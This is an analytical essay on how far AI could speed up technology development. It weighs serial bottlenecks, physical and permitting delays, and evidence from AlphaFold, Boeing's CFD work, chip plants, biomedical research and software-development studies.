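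It is too early to know whether drug projects have become shorter. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a typical project that started after July 2021 will not finish before 2031. Hill and Stein looked for an earlier sign in tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein. If missing structures had been holding this work back, researchers should have run more of these tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold was the first to supply. Basic research on these proteins did rise, by 16 to 25 per cent relative to proteins with known structures, but the binding tests showed no significant increase. The estimate for binding tests is imprecise and leaves out unpublished work inside drug companies. It also measures the number of tests rather than the time projects took, so a project that used a predicted structure might have moved faster without affecting the estimate.

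Google DeepMind (2025) describes a plant scientist in Zurich whose research timelines shrank drastically when his team used AlphaFold with genome comparisons. This is one researcher's experience, published by AlphaFold's developer, and it concerns basic research.

Even a perfect prediction of a protein's structure saves at most the time that determining the structure would have taken. If that was 12 months of a 120-month drug project, the speed-up is 1.11. It may be less, because researchers have often studied a protein's function and structure in parallel, so the structure may not have been on the critical path. Researchers first reported the structure of the protein that the HIV drug saquinavir targets in 1989. Approval in the US still took about six more years, until 1995, even though regulators had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic.

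### Computed airflow at Boeing

Aircraft designers have a longer history of replacing trials with calculation. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to compute how air flows around a shape instead of measuring it in a wind tunnel. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767, and would probably test no more than a dozen for the aircraft it later named the 787. A chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a talk by one of Boeing's chief engineers (Ball, 2008), appears to give 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787. The 767 figures may differ because separate wings were counted differently. On these figures, the number fell by a factor of between four and seven.

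Boeing (2004) still expected to use more than 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel time on the new aircraft, enough to keep one tunnel busy day and night for 20 months. It shortened the wait by using several tunnels, with four sites in the second round of tests. CFD mainly reduced the number of wings that reached a tunnel, and each wing that does reach one needs tests at high and low speeds and with its flaps in many positions.

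Total development time did not fall. Boeing launched the 767 in 1978, and it entered service in 1982. The company launched the 787 in 2004 and planned to have it in service in 2008, but delivered the first one in 2011. CFD may still have saved time, because the two aircraft were very different. Composite materials make up half of the 787, and much of the delay arose in production, where suppliers delivered large sections unfinished. Wing tests may also have been a small part of the schedule. If they were a tenth of the critical path, cutting them sevenfold would speed up development by a factor of only 1.09.

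Boeing also used CFD to design better wings. Ball lists more efficient aircraft and less testing among the results, and his chart suggests that the number of CFD runs rose about 60-fold between 1980 and 2005. This resembles Gustafson's law, because engineers used cheaper calculation to do a larger job. Ball says that CFD speeds up development, but he shows the shorter development cycle as a target.

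### What a calculation needs

Engineers validate a calculation by comparing its results with measurements before they rely on it. The more accurate the calculation, the more trials it can save. Suppose one design in twelve works, so a team testing designs at random needs 12 trials on average to find one. If a simulation screens the designs first, passing 90 per cent of the good ones and 25 per cent of the bad ones, then out of 1,200 designs, 90 good and 275 bad ones pass. About one in four of those works, so the team now needs about 4 trials, as on the example project's new route. If the simulation passed half of the bad designs instead, the team would need about 7.

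The team can learn these pass rates only from designs that somebody has already tested. Measuring a pass rate of 25 per cent with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 75 bad designs. Boeing could compare its calculations with decades of earlier wings, and AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had determined since the 1970s. A developer working on a new kind of device may have no such record, and would first have to run many of the trials that the simulation was meant to replace. The number of trials saved on a later project can therefore depend on trials run during an earlier one.

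Faster computers do not remove the need for validation. Ball says that in 1980 engineers had the equations for airflow but lacked the hardware to solve them. By 2008 their hardware was much better, but they still could not solve every problem that interested them. Calculating every eddy around a whole aircraft takes far too much computing, so engineers approximate the effects of turbulence and have to check the approximations. Ball also asks how engineers will learn to recognize a plausible answer if they do less testing. An AI system that had seen mostly simulations might have the same difficulty.

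In a chaotic system, prediction is difficult even with exact equations, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Amodei accepts this limit. For example, he thinks even very powerful AI could generally predict the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity only slightly further ahead than people can now. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting a different quantity. A wing designer mainly needs the average lift, which can be predictable even when the path of each eddy is not.

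### Surprises on a new route

Comparing the plan for a new route with the record of an old one makes the new route look faster than it is, because the record includes everything that went wrong and the plan includes only the stages that somebody has thought of. The 787 took about 80 per cent longer than planned from its launch to the first delivery. If the example's new route overran by as much, it would take 32 months instead of 18, only 4 fewer than the old route with overlapping stages. One aircraft cannot establish a typical overrun, but the planned speed-up of 6.7 needs a large allowance for surprises.

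The new route may also fail. If the developer finds out after 6 months that the existing plant cannot make the product, and only then starts the old route, the project takes 42 months. Starting the old route at the same time as the refit would avoid this delay, but the developer would have to pay for both. AI could help by finding the flaw before either starts, if reasoning can reveal it. But a material that cracks after a year in use might not show its weakness any sooner.

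### Working out a route in advance

A sceptic can ask anyone who claims that a shorter route exists to describe it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a kind of research that would do this. It responds to claims such as Ajeya Cotra's that a fast-growing population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks that researchers have studied how capable AI may become much more closely than how difficult such technologies are to build. It suggests three steps:

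1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

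Engineers have long practised exploratory engineering, working out detailed pathways to technologies that nobody can build yet. Epoch AI wants to add explicit assumptions about AI to this method and vary them to see how the answer changes. It could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design of a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder found that such an economy could double the system on a timescale of weeks.

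One objection is that nobody can predict what a system much smarter than people would do. Epoch AI replies that one can start with a weaker assumption, such as a billion AI systems that each at least match the top human experts in virtually all cognitive work. If these systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, people can debate which further abilities would be needed. This reasoning is sound, but finding a workable pathway is more informative than failing to find one. A workable pathway sets an upper limit on the time required, while analysts who find none may simply have missed one.

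Epoch AI defends the method with past successes, and admits that it selected them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years early. Both were right about what was possible, but their calculations did not establish how long the engineering would take. Epoch AI says its proposal is meant more to show that a plausible pathway exists than to date it. Testing a claimed speed-up, however, requires the third step's estimate of duration, and these successes provide little evidence that anyone can make that estimate well.

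Varying the assumptions shows which ones matter most, even when the total is uncertain. In the example, if AI thinks ten times as fast as the original team, both before the experiments and between rounds, the new route takes 22.8 months. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, the route takes 18.5 months. But if the existing plant is unsuitable and the developer needs a new factory, the project takes 36.5 months even with the faster AI. An analyst checking whether the new route is really shorter would learn more from an engineer's inspection of the plant than from a better forecast of how fast AI will think.

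## Physical and institutional delays under any plan

The best plan so far for the example project takes 18 months: 6 to refit a plant while the experiments run, and 12 for approval. A sceptic can accept everything that led to this plan, including instant thinking, overlapping stages and the new route, and still object that all 18 months are spent on things somebody has to run, measure, build or permit. The sceptic expects every other route to include such tasks too, though the tasks would differ. This objection is stronger than the transfer argument because it doesn't assume that an AI-led project keeps the old stages, their order or their proportions.

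The sceptic does have to count in months instead of shares. A floor is the least time a step can take under a stated route and stated rules. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, build one into a simple formula:

new duration = compressible time / acceleration + fixed time

In their invented example, a 36-month biomedical project includes 3 months of waiting for biology, such as the growth of a tumour, or about 8 per cent of the total. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the same 3-month wait makes up 83 per cent of it. Applying the original 8 per cent share to the shorter project would wrongly predict a wait of about nine days.

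### Four kinds of delay

Process time is how long a reaction, a cell culture or a foundation needs once it has started. More thinking can't speed up a given process, but a different process may be quicker. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut sintering, in which heat fuses a powder into a solid, from between 2 and 6 hours to 10 minutes. The saving hardly matters for one sample, but for a hundred samples that must run one after another, it cuts furnace time from between 8 and 25 days to 17 hours. Other processes can't be shortened as much, because cells have a maximum growth rate under given conditions and enzymes catalyse reactions at a limited rate.

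Queues form when demand for an instrument, a supplier or an expert exceeds capacity. One protein-engineering project in the same review took six months, including shipping delays. The team thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. So by the team's own estimate, the project spent most of its six months waiting. Abundant AI reasoning could supply the better planning, but continuous operation would probably require equipment reserved for one project. Experts' attention is also scarce. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, while reviewers in another spent only about six hours on each review in each round. More reviewers or instruments would shorten such waits, as would fewer requests, but the waits could get longer if AI makes requests easier to write.

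An observation can be missing because nobody has made it yet. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin's remark that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". A researcher consulted by Hebenstreit and colleagues gave the example of a study that looks for an effect three months after an intervention. No analysis on the first day can include the day-90 measurement. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign that predicts the later outcome, or find the answer in data collected for another purpose. But somebody has to wait the full three months at least once to learn that the early sign is reliable.

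Permission must come from a person or body with the authority to give it. Hebenstreit and colleagues report average times of 50 to 138 days for research ethics approval. Better documents can shorten this a little, but the rest of the delay depends on the number of reviewers, how often the committee meets and what the rules require.

Delays are easy to misclassify. Taking blood from 200 people is closer to a queue than to a biological limit, because ten clinics could do it in about a tenth of the time one clinic would need, if the volunteers were available. Another consulted researcher said that it takes a definite time, which would be true for one clinic. Conversely, a stage called "approval" may consist largely of watching for side effects, which reforming the regulator's office would not speed up.

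### Building time and permission time for chip plants

Companies build similar chip factories under many governments, so comparing them can show how much of a construction stage is physical. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compares about 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas. These figures exclude the time before construction, when companies obtain their first permits.

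In the United States, the average time to build a plant rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Newer plants are more complicated, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days over the same period, and China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. The American figure for the 2010s covers just 22 plants, so a few troubled projects could have affected it. Still, physical limits on construction speed probably don't explain a large part of the eight-month increase.

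Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, separates the time before construction from the time after it. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives its figures, in months:

| Region | Permits and design | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 |
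| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 |

The totals cover the time from permits and design to the first wafers, according to TechSpot, and assume that building starts at the earliest date in the range. An American plant takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those months come before construction starts and 11 come after, so slow initial permits explain less than half of the difference.

The table's two columns do not cleanly separate permission from physical work. The table counts design together with permits, although design is thinking, which AI might shorten, and some permission time falls within the building stage. Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025) quotes C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, who said that its Arizona plant had taken at least twice as long as one in Taiwan and that every step required a permit. Work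 habits also affect building time. Taiwanese crews, unlike American and European ones, build round the clock, and an Exyte executive says that experienced Taiwanese builders need fewer detailed blueprints. A large plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, according to Semiconductor Digest, and a developer can divide at least some of that among more people or shifts.

Exyte's durations are shorter than VerWey's. VerWey gives construction times of 21 months in Taiwan and 30 in the United States for the 2010s, while Exyte gives 13 and 24. VerWey also finds that Southeast Asia was the slowest region over the thirty years, whereas Exyte ranks Singapore and Malaysia second fastest. VerWey averaged actual projects, including slow ones, and Exyte may be describing how long a well-run project takes today. Both find that projects take longer in the United States than in Taiwan, and that the gap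 persists after construction begins.

The floor for building a given kind of plant can be no higher than the fastest time on record. If a Taiwanese crew can build one in 13 months, the floor is 13 months or less, however long other countries take. The example project's factory took 24 months, the same as the American figure. On the old route, with the factory started on the first day, building it in 13 months would cut the project from 36 months to 25 without any better thinking about the product, for an overall speed-up of 4.8.

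Faster permits would help much less in mining. A White House report that VerWey quotes gives ten years, excluding permits, as a reasonable minimum for developing a project to supply critical minerals. That is an industry benchmark for companies with ordinary budgets and human geologists, so the true minimum could be much lower. Even so, a developer whose plan depended on a new mine would have to explain which parts of the ten-year process it expected to shorten.

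### What stays scarce when reasoning is abundant

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives the sceptic's reply in its most general form. Nathan DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico. He supposes that AI does nearly every scientific task possible at a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people, and asks what would then limit science. He calls his answer the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses, software and analyses become cheap compared with the experiment needed to test them, and four things hold science back:

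- selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve further work
- physical access to instruments, materials and observations
- validation, or establishing which claims the evidence supports
- institutional choice, in which somebody decides whether to act on the result and answers for the decision.

He illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but only two fit into the instrument schedule. Researchers then have to link the measurements to calibration records and each sample's history before they can call a composition successful. A project leader may still have to choose between the candidate they would learn most from and the one required for an urgent mission.

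DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument, which is that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable agents should reduce the effort they take too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something inference cannot supply. A model has no access to a measurement nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

The reply works, but it concedes more than DeBardeleben suggests. Better reasoning could improve the choice of six compositions out of 40 and most of the work of checking an analysis. Of his four scarcities, only physical access and institutional choice are mostly unaffected by better reasoning, and better selection reduces the need for access. Suppose the instrument in his example can take two samples every six months. Testing all six compositions would take 18 months, but if the agents rank them well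 enough to put the best one in the first pair, the programme has its material after six months.

Agents that share a mistaken assumption could produce bad rankings without anyone noticing, so DeBardeleben wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. In the example, reserving one of the two places would double the time needed to test the six compositions, but it could save years if the assumption were wrong.

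He thinks laboratories where agents choose, run and analyse experiments in a continuous loop can partly relieve the shortage of access. These laboratories help most with standard samples and procedures, and much less in fields that depend on rare events or a few large facilities. He says the physical limit does not apply to mathematics and parts of computer science, because a computer can both propose an answer and check it.

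The paper does not estimate how long any of the remaining steps take. Two weeks at an instrument and ten years of observing patients both lie outside computation, but they would affect a project very differently. DeBardeleben's own laboratory would also become more valuable if he were right, though that is no reason to reject the argument. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it shows only that minimum times exist and leaves open whether they are long.

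### Estimates for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues try to quantify the limits. They collected 20 reported accelerations from 16 publications. Most were either modest, at less than 3 times, or very large. From the modest ones, they estimate that current AI could make both mental and physical research tasks about twice as fast. For much more advanced systems, they use speedups of 100 times for mental tasks and up to 25 times for physical ones. The next table gives the duration in months of their 36-month project, which consists of 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and the 3 fixed months.

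| Mental work | Laboratory work at the old speed | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the old speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right gives a speed-up of 10. The 3 fixed months would limit it to 12 even if everything else took no time.

The factor of 25 is less certain than it appears in the formula. One of the studies behind the range describes an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, 16 samples at a time. By hand, at half a day each, they would have taken 344 days, so the system was about 40 times as fast. But each of its 43 batches took about four and a half hours, roughly the half day a chemist needs for one experiment. The system was faster because it ran samples side by side and worked through the night, and no single result arrived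 much sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues say that automated laboratories gain speed mostly in this way. If each experiment in the 36-month project depended on the previous one, the project might take nearer 12 months than 3.6, a speed-up of about 3.

Hebenstreit and colleagues include two institutional delays, ethics approval and publication, in the mental category. At 100 times the usual speed, 17 weeks of peer review would take a little over a day. However much authors' thinking improved, this would happen only if journals let AI systems do nearly all the reviewing and had people approve the result, as the study assumes in its most advanced scenario.

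Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about a project each had led from conception to publication. These projects took 72 months on average, of which 52 were what the study counts as mental work. All seven who gave an opinion on experiment design thought a 100-fold speedup was too high. Seven of the eight thought the factor for generating hypotheses was too high, and seven of eight thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. They were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four of seven found 100-fold plausible for ethics approval, as did four of eight for writing papers and three of eight for publication, while the others were divided between too high and too low.

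This only partly supports the sceptic. Designing experiments and generating hypotheses are kinds of thinking, so the researchers doubted the AI at least as much as they worried about slow biology. They also thought institutional steps could speed up more easily than scientific ones, although one said the speed of peer review could not be changed. All eight rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb the new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight people are too few to establish much, and they were judging systems that nobody had yet built.

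Their average project took 72 months, including 20 months of laboratory work. If AI made the non-laboratory work 100 times faster, and the laboratory work 25 times faster except for fixed biological waiting time, the project would take 4.2 months with 3 months of waiting, a speed-up of 17, and 12.8 months with 12 months of waiting, a speed-up of 5.6. A better estimate of the waiting time would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how fast AI will think.

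Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately restricted the study to existing research methods. They left out changes such as replacing a biological experiment with a simulation, because they considered these too hard to predict and quantify. That is reasonable for a study meant to be useful in the near future, but it means the months they treat as fixed apply only to current methods. A researcher who can get the answer from cells in a week no longer has to wait three months for an animal experiment. The estimates are therefore a good response to someone who expects AI to make existing methods a thousand times faster, but they don't address Amodei's expectation that AI will find new ones.

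### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought, whose interviews with AI researchers appeared earlier, starts from a model in which progress depends only on research effort. Because discoveries get harder and parallel researchers duplicate work, effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century's progress. Forethought expects far more growth than that, ten-million-fold even in its conservative scenario, in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

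Forethought accepts the sceptic's premise that drug trials and sequences of dependent experiments take time, and that extra thinking becomes less useful without a matching increase in laboratories. To allow for this, it rounds the required growth up to 1,000-fold and then multiplies it by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold is still a thousandth of the conservative forecast, so it concludes that physical limits are unlikely to prevent the result.

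This allowance assumes that a developer can compensate for slow experiments with more thought. How far that works depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. With the example project's weights and an elasticity of 1, a thousand times the thought produces 16 times the output, and ten thousand times produces 40. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't exceed 1.67 times its original level, however much thought is added. Forethought's margin of safety is therefore very large if enough thought can replace any experiment, but worthless if some experiments are irreplaceable.

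Forethought has other arguments that don't depend on this allowance. One is that total progress is an average over all fields, so a century's worth could occur even if medicine and particle physics stood still. If half of all progress sped up 20-fold and the other half continued at its old pace, the average would be 10.5 times the old pace. The arithmetic is right, but the average treats progress in mathematics as a substitute for progress in medicine.

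Forethought also expects developers to make far better use of their equipment. When experiments are the bottleneck, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing them and analysing the results. Researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and hire people or eventually build robots to run more experiments in parallel. This argument is strong for queues and for stages that were long because nobody had time to plan them, but much weaker for an effect that takes three months to appear. Forethought adds that AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years and master many fields at once, which again increases the amount of thinking available.

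Forethought's forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade means an average speed-up of 10 times. If a technology went through ten generations in the past century, each lasting ten years and depending on measurements of the one before, fitting all ten into a decade would allow one year for each. If physical and institutional delays took at least one year per generation, no time would remain for other work. If they took at least two years, the speed-up could not exceed 5 times. The forecast could still come true for technology as a whole if few technologies depend on such chains, or if a new route lets developers skip some generations.

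Forethought agrees with the sceptic that institutions keep rigid schedules and that people will not think much faster. It treats this mainly as a danger, because leaders would have to make momentous decisions with too little time to understand them. That danger arises only where developers can go ahead without waiting for the decisions. If new technologies had to wait, the century of progress would take longer.

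### Whom institutional stages bind

A rule that requires a licence before sale constrains a company that wants to sell openly in that country. It has little effect on a developer that uses its product privately, or on a government that builds a weapon and writes its own rules. A developer that breaks the rule avoids the whole approval time but loses lawful customers and risks punishment. The minimum delay set by a rule therefore depends on who runs the project, while a physical delay, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow, doesn't depend on whether the developer obeys the law.

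Governments can also remove such minimum delays. They may waive part of a requirement in an emergency, as the United States did for COVID-19 vaccines, or change the law. American federal environmental reviews that end in a full impact statement took 4.5 years on average in a sample of 1,276 that VerWey cites. He worried in 2021 that a chip plant might have to go through one just because it had accepted federal subsidies. The United States has since exempted certain chip plants from federal environmental assessments. But state and local governments grant most American environmental permits, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, so a federal exemption removes only part of the wait.

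A regulator can sometimes reduce delays without weakening protection. Intel's flexible air permit for its plant in Aloha, Oregon, let it change equipment without asking each time, as long as total emissions stayed within an agreed limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed separate permits, and said this saved hundreds of business days. An AI-led developer that revises its design every week would benefit even more from such a permit. Regulators could grant one only where they can measure the relevant harm, as they can with emissions, and stop the developer when it reaches the limit.

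Developers can also move projects elsewhere. Representatives of Intel said that continued delays would probably have sent the investment to another American state, or to the company's plants in Ireland or Israel, though companies have an obvious interest in telling regulators this. VerWey gives the example of GlobalFoundries, which chose to expand its plant in Singapore instead of the one in New York, but Singapore also offers prepared land and ready-built facilities. TSMC went ahead in Arizona although building there took at least twice as long as at home. Speed is one consideration among several, so the slowest country's rules do not set a minimum delay for every developer, but not every project will move to the country with the fastest rules.

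Some approvals may be hard to remove even for a government that wants to. DeBardeleben argues that somebody has to accept responsibility for a risky decision, and that present AI agents cannot, because an institution has no way to make an agent's future depend on its conduct. An agent can prepare the analysis and argue against it, but a named person or body still has to decide. The decision itself can be quick, but the person needs time to understand what they are about to sign. DeBardeleben cites a warning by Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of agent actions can overload overseers until review becomes routine approval, which would take almost no time but provide almost no protection.

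AI may also make institutional stages longer. DeBardeleben expects easily generated material to overwhelm review queues. Suppose a regulator with no backlog can handle 100 applications a year, and AI-led developers start sending 150 a year. After two years, 100 applications are waiting, so a new applicant waits an extra year before anyone opens the file. The regulator could use AI to read applications faster, but only if the law allows it and the regulator isn't too cautious to do so.

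Governments may also add rules because of AI. Forethought suggests that requiring tests before the release of an advanced AI system, with conditions attached, could usefully slow the fastest period of change. It adds that such rules would probably need international agreement, since they might otherwise just give an advantage to countries without them. A forecast that treats today's approval times as the worst case could therefore be too optimistic, particularly for the technologies that frighten people most.

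### Approval in the example project

A fixed approval of 12 months limits the example project to a speed-up of 120/12, or 10, whatever the developer does before it. Suppose the regulator's staff spend 3 of those months reading documents, and the other 9 go to observing the product in use. If AI cuts the reading time to zero and the regulator accepts this, the limit rises to 120/9, or 13.3. The 18-month plan then takes 15 months.

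The number of experimental rounds the regulator requires matters more. Suppose the new route needs only four rounds because simulations replace the other eight. If the regulator rejects the simulations and requires all 12 rounds, the experiments take 12 months again. The refit can be finished in that time, and the project takes 24 months.

| Conditions | Plan on the new route, in months | Speed-up | Limit for any plan |
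|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes 12 months | 18 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Office review removed | 15 | 8 | 13.3 |
| All 12 rounds required | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Backlog adds 12 months | 30 | 4 | 5 |

The limit in the third row assumes that the 12 rounds must run one after another and finish before approval begins. The limit would be looser if the regulator let the developer run them in parallel, and the 18-month plan would be possible again if the regulator accepted the simulations. The regulator would have good reason to hesitate if nobody had tested the simulations on this kind of product. The developer could run all 12 rounds on its first project and publish how well the simulations had predicted the results. This would add six months to that project but might save six months on each later one.

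## What AI-led projects have shown so far

If old serial fractions transfer, projects should get faster as AI takes over the thinking, until the speed-up levels off near the ceiling computed from the historical record. The example project would never exceed a speed-up of 1.67. If they do not transfer, the share of the work that AI fails to speed up should shrink as developers redesign their projects, and some speed-ups should exceed the old ceilings.

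The only direct test of these predictions is an AI-led project, in which AI systems plan and carry out most of the work and people mainly set the goal and judge the result. Most of the evidence, however, comes from AI-assisted projects, in which people keep the old sequence of stages and use AI in some of them. Both sides would expect a stall in AI-assisted projects, because people have not yet redesigned much of the process.

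### Inferring a serial fraction from a speed-up

Amdahl's law predicts a speed-up from a serial fraction. In 1990, Alan Karp and Horace Flatt rearranged the law so that programmers could infer the serial fraction from a measured speed-up. *Measuring parallel processor performance* applies their method to benchmark results and to winners of the Gordon Bell Award, a prize for parallel computing.

Take the running time on one processor as 1 and call the serial fraction e. On N processors the job takes e + (1 − e)/N, which must equal 1/speed-up. Solving for e gives the Karp–Flatt metric:

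e = (1/speed-up − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For a technology project, N is how many times faster the thinking goes. In the example project, making thinking ten times faster and changing nothing else cut the project from 120 months to 76.8, or 0.64 of its original length. The metric gives (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.6, the serial fraction the example started with.

Programmers learn more by repeating the measurement with different numbers of processors. If e stays the same, Amdahl's law describes the program well. If e grows with N, the program has an overhead problem, according to lecture slides from HPI, a German computing institute. The extra processors may be spending their time exchanging messages. Projects can have overhead too. If AI-led developers swamped the regulator and approval took an extra 12 months, the example project would take 88.8 months and e would rise to 0.71.

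Redesigning the project greatly lowers e. On the new route, the project took 22.8 months with thinking ten times as fast, which makes e 0.1. This is slightly too low because e is calculated as if everything outside the serial part became ten times faster, whereas the new route removed some of the work. With thinking a hundred times as fast, the project took 18.5 months and e is 0.15, which is about right because 18 of the original 120 months remain however fast the thinking becomes.

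Testing whether an old serial fraction transfers requires either a value measured before AI arrived or speed-ups at several values of N. One speed-up alone isn't enough, because the formula gives a value of e for any speed-up.

### From commits to releases

Software development offers several values of N. Programmers record small changes as commits, bundle these into pull requests for colleagues to review, and eventually publish a release for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks later.

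When using every kind of AI tool, developers made 180 per cent more commits and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. If N is the ratio of commits (2.8) and the speed-up is the ratio of releases (1.3), the serial fraction would be 0.64 and the maximum speed-up 1.56.

That calculation is rough. The 180 per cent is an upper figure that adds separate estimates for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work unsupervised. Unsupervised agents cannot publish a release, so the 30 per cent excludes them. Without them, developers make 2.45 times as many commits, and the serial fraction is 0.61.

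The calculated serial fraction also depends on which activity is used for N. Agents working alongside developers increased lines of code 8.4-fold, commits 2.1-fold and pull requests 1.7-fold, while releases rose by a fifth. The serial fraction is 0.81 based on lines of code, 0.68 based on commits and 0.57 based on pull requests.

Releases per week measure throughput, not latency (the time each release takes). The speed-up is the same for both if each developer carries out every stage alone and finishes one release before starting the next. In practice the two speed-ups can differ, because developers wait for one another's reviews and can respond to faster coding by putting more into each release.

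Comparing the tools with one another is still informative despite these problems. The ranges in the next table reflect only the statistical uncertainty in the number of releases.

| Tool | Commits | Releases | Implied serial fraction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 1.36 times | 1.10 times | 0.65 | 0.42–0.92 |
| Agents alongside the developer | 2.09 times | 1.20 times | 0.68 | 0.61–0.75 |
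| Claude Code, one of these agents | 2.99 times | 1.29 times | 0.66 | 0.56–0.78 |

The serial fraction hardly changes as the gain in commits grows from about a third to a factor of three, as Amdahl's law predicts for a fixed process. But developers who used OpenAI's Codex in this way made 94 per cent more commits and published almost no extra releases, which implies a serial fraction close to 1. People who choose different tools may also differ in what they build and how often they publish it.

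These are AI-assisted projects, so a stable fraction is weak evidence about AI-led ones. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but they acknowledge that developers would in practice reallocate their time, which is one of the changes that could make an old fraction stop applying. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that the findings reflect workflows from before AI. He suggests smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company that did this could lower its serial fraction without better AI.

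There may be another bottleneck after publishing. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

### A company that changed its reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company as it reorganised part of its process. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

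The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods, which use only developers who had not yet adopted AI for comparison, give average factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

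The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers submitted more new features and bug fixes, so they did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and in a month-by-month analysis the gain reached a factor of 1.5 after three months and 2.0 after nine. Developers who were already doing well may have used AI more, which would exaggerate this growth.

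The gain was about 44 per cent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022 and 12 per cent in older ones, where it might be zero. Electric motors similarly spread more easily in new factories. However, the newer code also uses more modern programming languages, and He and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the code's age from that of its language.

Review was the obvious candidate for a serial stage. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. To keep its old standard of review, the company would have needed each reviewer to do about twice as much. Instead it let automated tools do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

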